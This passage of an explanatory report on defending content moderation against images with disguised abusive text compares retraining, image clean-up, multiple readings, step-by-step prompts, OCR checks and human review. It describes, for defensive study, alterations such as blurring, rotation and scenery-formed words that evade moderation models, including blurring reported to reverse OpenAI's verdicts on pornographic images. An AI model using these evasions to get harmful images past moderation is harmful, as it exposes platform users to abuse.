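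Marchiori and colleagues argue that most tests of adversarial training use too narrow a range of models. An attacker who cannot see inside the target model usually develops the altered images on a substitute. The substitute may differ from the target in the source of its training images, its design, and the balance between classes in its training data. Each of these can match or differ, which gives eight situations.

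To cover them, the researchers used three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They collected separate sets of pictures from Google and Bing, used three model designs and four class balances, and trained each combination in ten ways:

**2 picture sources × 3 designs × 4 balances × 10 training methods = 240 models**

One of the ten methods used only unaltered training pictures. Each of the other nine altered about 20% of the training pictures. The researchers then tested the models with 13 kinds of alteration, in about 130,000 evaluations. Six of the 13, including blur, noise and a black box over part of the picture, require no knowledge of any model and so resemble the alterations in OASIS. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) extends this approach to software that detects faked images.

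An earlier study, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), found that mismatches between the attacker's substitute model and the target noticeably weakened attacks. This helps defenders when attackers calculate their changes on a substitute, but it helps little with scribbled or mirrored text, which is not tailored to any model.

Moderation researchers can borrow the design of the test. In the OASIS experiment, the training and test pictures matched in almost every respect because both were made from the same tweets, with the same generator and the same alterations. A more realistic test would change one of these at a time. It could first use abusive sentences from another dataset, then pictures that users had altered themselves, and finally alterations absent from training.

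Changing only the sentences could make a large difference to accuracy. Marchiori and colleagues cite research showing that hate speech models often do well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on others, because researchers collect and label such data in different ways. A retrained system might still read a scribbled sentence from a new dataset correctly but misclassify it.

### Why outsiders cannot retrain a commercial service

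Wang and colleagues explain in both the OASIS and MTTM papers that they could not repeat the retraining on commercial products. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model, which requires access that the companies do not provide.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect retraining to help commercial services, because the underlying models are similar. This is plausible, but the services failed in different ways, so the same 1,000 pictures would not suit them all. In the OASIS test, Google caught every rotated picture of abusive text and Baidu missed every one, so only Baidu could have benefited from training on rotated text. A company would also have to weigh any benefit against false positives among its customers' images, which outsiders cannot see.

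An outsider can send the same test pictures to a service a year later and check whether it misses fewer of them. If it does, the cause might be retraining, a new OCR engine or a lower threshold, and the outsider could not tell which from the miss rate alone. If the company had trained on the published test pictures, the service might recognise those and still miss new ones. The outsider would therefore need to generate new pictures, including harmless ones to check for false alarms.

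General-purpose models can be more accessible for this kind of experiment. Yang and colleagues retrained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which required at least ten examples. OpenAI ran the training on its own computers, so the researchers never had access to the model's internal parameters. If the company offers fine-tuning for such a model, a platform that uses it as a moderator could retrain it and test the result on altered harmless text and on new kinds of alteration.

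## Defences that leave the classifier unchanged

A customer of a moderation service cannot retrain its model, but can choose which version of a picture to send, how many times to send it, and what to do with the result. A platform that uses a general vision-language model can also rewrite the model's instructions. These measures do not add moderation categories that the service lacks.

### Cleaning up the image

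Blurring an image has a similar effect to squinting or stepping back, which people often do when they can't make out a word formed by trees. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so the leaves merge and only the broad areas of light and dark remain.

Qu and colleagues tried blurring, shrinking, edge detection and other changes on their pictures of hateful messages hidden in scenery. The best combination was blurring followed by histogram equalisation, which adjusts contrast by spreading out the brightness values. With it, GPT-4o flagged 70% of the pictures, up from 3%, and Q16 flagged 82%, up from 21%.

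They had 260 harmless pictures that hid only digits, but they do not report how often the models flagged harmless pictures after the same clean-up. This gap matters most for Q16, which flagged 17% of harmless pictures even without clean-up. Q16 also flagged 82% of the cleaned-up pictures, slightly more than the 79% it flagged when the same messages were drawn plainly. Clean-up shouldn't make a hidden word easier to recognise than plain print, so the blurry, high-contrast look may have triggered some of the flags.

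Cleaning up an image can also make ordinary text unreadable. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested blurring and equalisation on letters, digits and Chinese characters. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on characters formed by scenery rose from 3.8% to 39.6%, but accuracy on small characters in plain print fell from 97.1% to 10.0%. On MMStar, a set of general questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 24.0%.

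Blurring can even hide harmful content that a service would otherwise catch. Alecci and colleagues used it as an attack, and strong enough blurring reversed most of OpenAI's verdicts on pornographic images. A platform should therefore check both the original and the cleaned-up copy.

Some models don't benefit from shrinking the images. Peng and colleagues shrank the 1,076 images from a working moderation system and scored the resulting transcripts out of 100.

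| Model (October 2026) | Original | Mildly shrunk | Strongly shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Strong shrinking more than doubled the scores of Qwen and Gemini, but halved Claude's. A method that works with one product may not work with another, or with the next version of the same product.

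### Combining several readings

Tu and colleagues avoided most of the damage by giving the model the original image and three cleaned-up copies together. Qwen3-VL-8B then identified 77.2% of the characters formed by scenery and 97.9% of the small plain characters. Its MMStar accuracy was 68.0%, close to the original 71.0%, but fell to 25.5% without the original image.

The three copies help because each suits a different size of lettering. With the original and only the most heavily processed copy, the model read 76% of the large hidden characters and 47% of the small ones. With the original and only the most lightly processed copy, it read 15% of the large characters and 88% of the small ones. With all three copies, it read 77% of the large and 92% of the small. The extra copies nearly tripled the amount of input, but raised the average processing time only from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

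However, every picture in the hidden-character test contained a character, and the prompt included this information. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model would report a nonexistent word in an ordinary photograph of a forest.

Peng and colleagues also supplied a shrunken copy alongside the original, but saw more damage to performance on other tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's transcription score rose from 26.5 to 59.0 (retraining raised it to 88.6), but its score on questions about diagrams fell from 86.7 to 52.4. The damage may have been greater because they left the prompt unchanged, whereas Tu and colleagues explained in their prompt for hidden characters that all the pictures were views of the same image.

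A moderation service usually returns a separate verdict for each copy, so the customer has to combine them. The simplest rule is to flag a picture if any reading flags it. If each reading flags a picture with probability *p*, and the readings are independent, then for *n* readings:

**chance of a flag = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

Suppose each reading catches 60% of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The second column below assumes that the readings fail independently. The third assumes that every reading misses the same fifth of the harmful pictures, and that each independently catches 75% of the rest.

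| Readings | Harmful caught, independent failures | Harmful caught, shared failures | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 7.8% |

When the readings tend to miss the same harmful posts, extra readings soon catch few more of them, but false flags keep rising. Among 10,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, the second reading catches 15 more harmful posts and flags about 194 more harmless ones. The third catches about four more and flags about 190 more harmless ones. False flags rise more slowly if the readings also tend to make the same mistakes on harmless posts.

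Based on the 2023 OASIS results, Google and Baidu would have covered each other's weaknesses on rotated text and on text with lines through it. But the services' failures overlapped heavily on blurred text. The five catch rates add up to only 16%, so a platform that bought all five services could have expected to catch at most about 16% of those pictures.

A platform could instead require two of three readings to agree. In the example with independent failures, this would catch 65% of harmful pictures and flag only 0.1% of harmless ones. Real detectors may do worse, since the less precise ones can add false alarms to the vote's results. *NatGVD* (2025), a study of software that looks for security flaws in code, combined three detectors by majority vote. Individually, they missed 33%, 53% and 36% of the altered test programs, and together they missed 17%. But the vote produced 56% more false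 positives than one of the detectors alone.

Extra readings also count towards a customer's request limit. At Microsoft's default limit of ten multimodal requests a second, a platform that sends four copies of every picture can check only 2.5 pictures a second.

### Asking the model to reason step by step

The standard SmuggleBench prompt already included an instruction to transcribe any text before judging the image. Li and colleagues also tried a longer prompt on the largest Qwen3-VL model, instructing it to describe odd textures and tiny details, transcribe all text however small or blurred, consider coded meanings, and only then give a verdict.

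| Type of image (April 2026) | Missed, standard prompt | Missed, longer prompt | Transcribed, standard prompt | Transcribed, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 96.0% | 84.9% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Handwriting | 73.0% | 66.0% | 33.7% | 31.7% |
| Words formed by scenery | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Disguised as an everyday object | 94.0% | 93.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Split across the picture | 91.0% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
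| **Average of the nine types** | **90.4%** | **83.2%** | **31.1%** | **32.8%** |

The false-positive rate on 1,700 ordinary web images rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. Most of the extra detections don't seem to come from better reading, since the model transcribed fewer of the handwritten messages but flagged more of them. The longer prompt also named more kinds of harm, including harassment, self-harm and illegal activity, so some of the improvement may come from a broader policy rather than from reasoning.

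At these rates, a platform with 1,000 disguised harmful images among a million uploads would catch 72 more of them but wrongly flag about 27,000 more harmless images, or about 375 for each extra catch. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 0.6% to 0.4%. That share rose in the same calculation for the smaller model that Li and colleagues retrained.

Li and colleagues used about a tenth of SmuggleBench to compare four sizes of Qwen3-VL with versions that reason before answering. The reasoning version missed more harmful images at every size. At the largest size, it missed 93.8%, compared with 88.9% for the standard version.

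Telling a model to alter a picture can't replace changing the pixels. Qu and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to blur the picture, shrink it and raise its contrast as part of their reasoning. GPT-4o flagged 0.4% of the hidden words with this prompt, compared with 2.3% with simpler prompts. When the researchers actually blurred the pictures and adjusted the contrast, it flagged 70% of the hidden messages. *SemVink* (2025) reports the same pattern for eleven models. They recognised between 0% and 5.36% of hidden words and objects, even with hints or worked examples, but did better when the researchers shrank the pictures. People also struggled with this test set. Two readers tested by Peng and colleagues found the hidden text in only 36% of the images on average, even when allowed to squint.

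Reasoning also takes time. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) measured processing times for posts with up to four images. A Qwen3-VL model without reasoning always took less than half a second, while the reasoning version took nearly four seconds for four images. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two models that check chatbot answers. The one that returned only a label was more accurate and about 150 times faster than the one that reasoned first. The reasoning model gave the image only about 6% of its attention, compared with 47% if attention had been spread evenly. The paper cautions that low attention doesn't prove the model ignored the image.

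### Checking the transcript as well as the picture

A platform can also send an OCR transcript to a text classifier and flag the post if either that classifier or the image check flags it. It should run both checks on every picture, because the image check may find nothing suspicious in a photograph of a park with harmful text on it.

*KidsNanny* tested this approach on 44 images whose safety depended mainly on their words. Its system caught all 25 harmful images, while ShieldGemma 2, which has no separate OCR step, caught 21 and took about nine times as long. KidsNanny wrongly flagged eight of the 19 harmless images, so only 76% of its flags were correct, and ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 14. With so few images, KidsNanny's true miss rate could still be around 10%, and the developers were testing their own product.

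Transcribing videos takes far more processing, because the software has to read many frames. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) compared two ways of finding fraud in short videos. OCR followed by a language model processed about 450,000 units of visual input per video, while a single large vision-language model processed about 14,000. Both took around two minutes per video, because most of the time went to decoding the video and generating the answer. The single model was simpler to run, but it was less accurate and, because of its size, more expensive to operate.

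The transcript adds little when OCR cannot find the letters or when the insult depends on the picture.

### Sending unreadable writing to people

Alecci and colleagues recommend passing uncertain or high-risk cases to further checks or human reviewers. But a service that fails to read the threat in the park photograph may label the picture safe with high confidence, so the platform needs a signal that the picture contains writing the software could not read.

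A vision-language model sometimes provides such a defence. Peng and colleagues asked three models to transcribe the text in the 1,076 original images, then sorted the replies that scored zero.

| Reply (October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it cannot read the text or view the image | 561 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 19 | 437 | 445 |
| Wrong text | 365 | 307 | 371 |
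| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All replies scoring zero** | **947** | **744** | **816** |

If a platform sent every "cannot read" reply to a human reviewer, it would recover 59% of GPT-6 Astra's complete failures, but none of Claude's or Gemini's. Sending every empty reply would recover more than half of Claude's and Gemini's, but photographs with no writing should also produce empty replies, so reviewers would receive most of those too. Wrong transcripts are the hardest to spot because they look like correct ones.

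OCR offers another sign, because it detects text before reading it. If the detector marks a line of text but the recogniser returns nothing or random characters, the platform can send the image to a human reviewer. It can do the same when the original and a shrunken copy produce different transcripts. These rules would miss text that the detector never finds, and the share of harmless images sent to reviewers would depend on the platform's uploads. If the rules selected 1% of a million uploads, reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours.

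A platform that runs an open model could also train a small separate classifier on the encoder's vectors to select pictures for review, without changing the model. Peng and colleagues found that these vectors indicate the presence of hidden text much more reliably than its content. They demonstrated this only on generated pictures, so the classifier's false-positive rate on real uploads is unknown.

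Reviewers can also miss hidden text when they work quickly. Tu and colleagues' ten participants read about 99% of the hidden characters with unlimited time, but only 60% when each picture appeared for one second. Showing reviewers a blurred or shrunken copy beside the original would help, since Qu and colleagues' annotators noticed many of the hidden words only in such copies.
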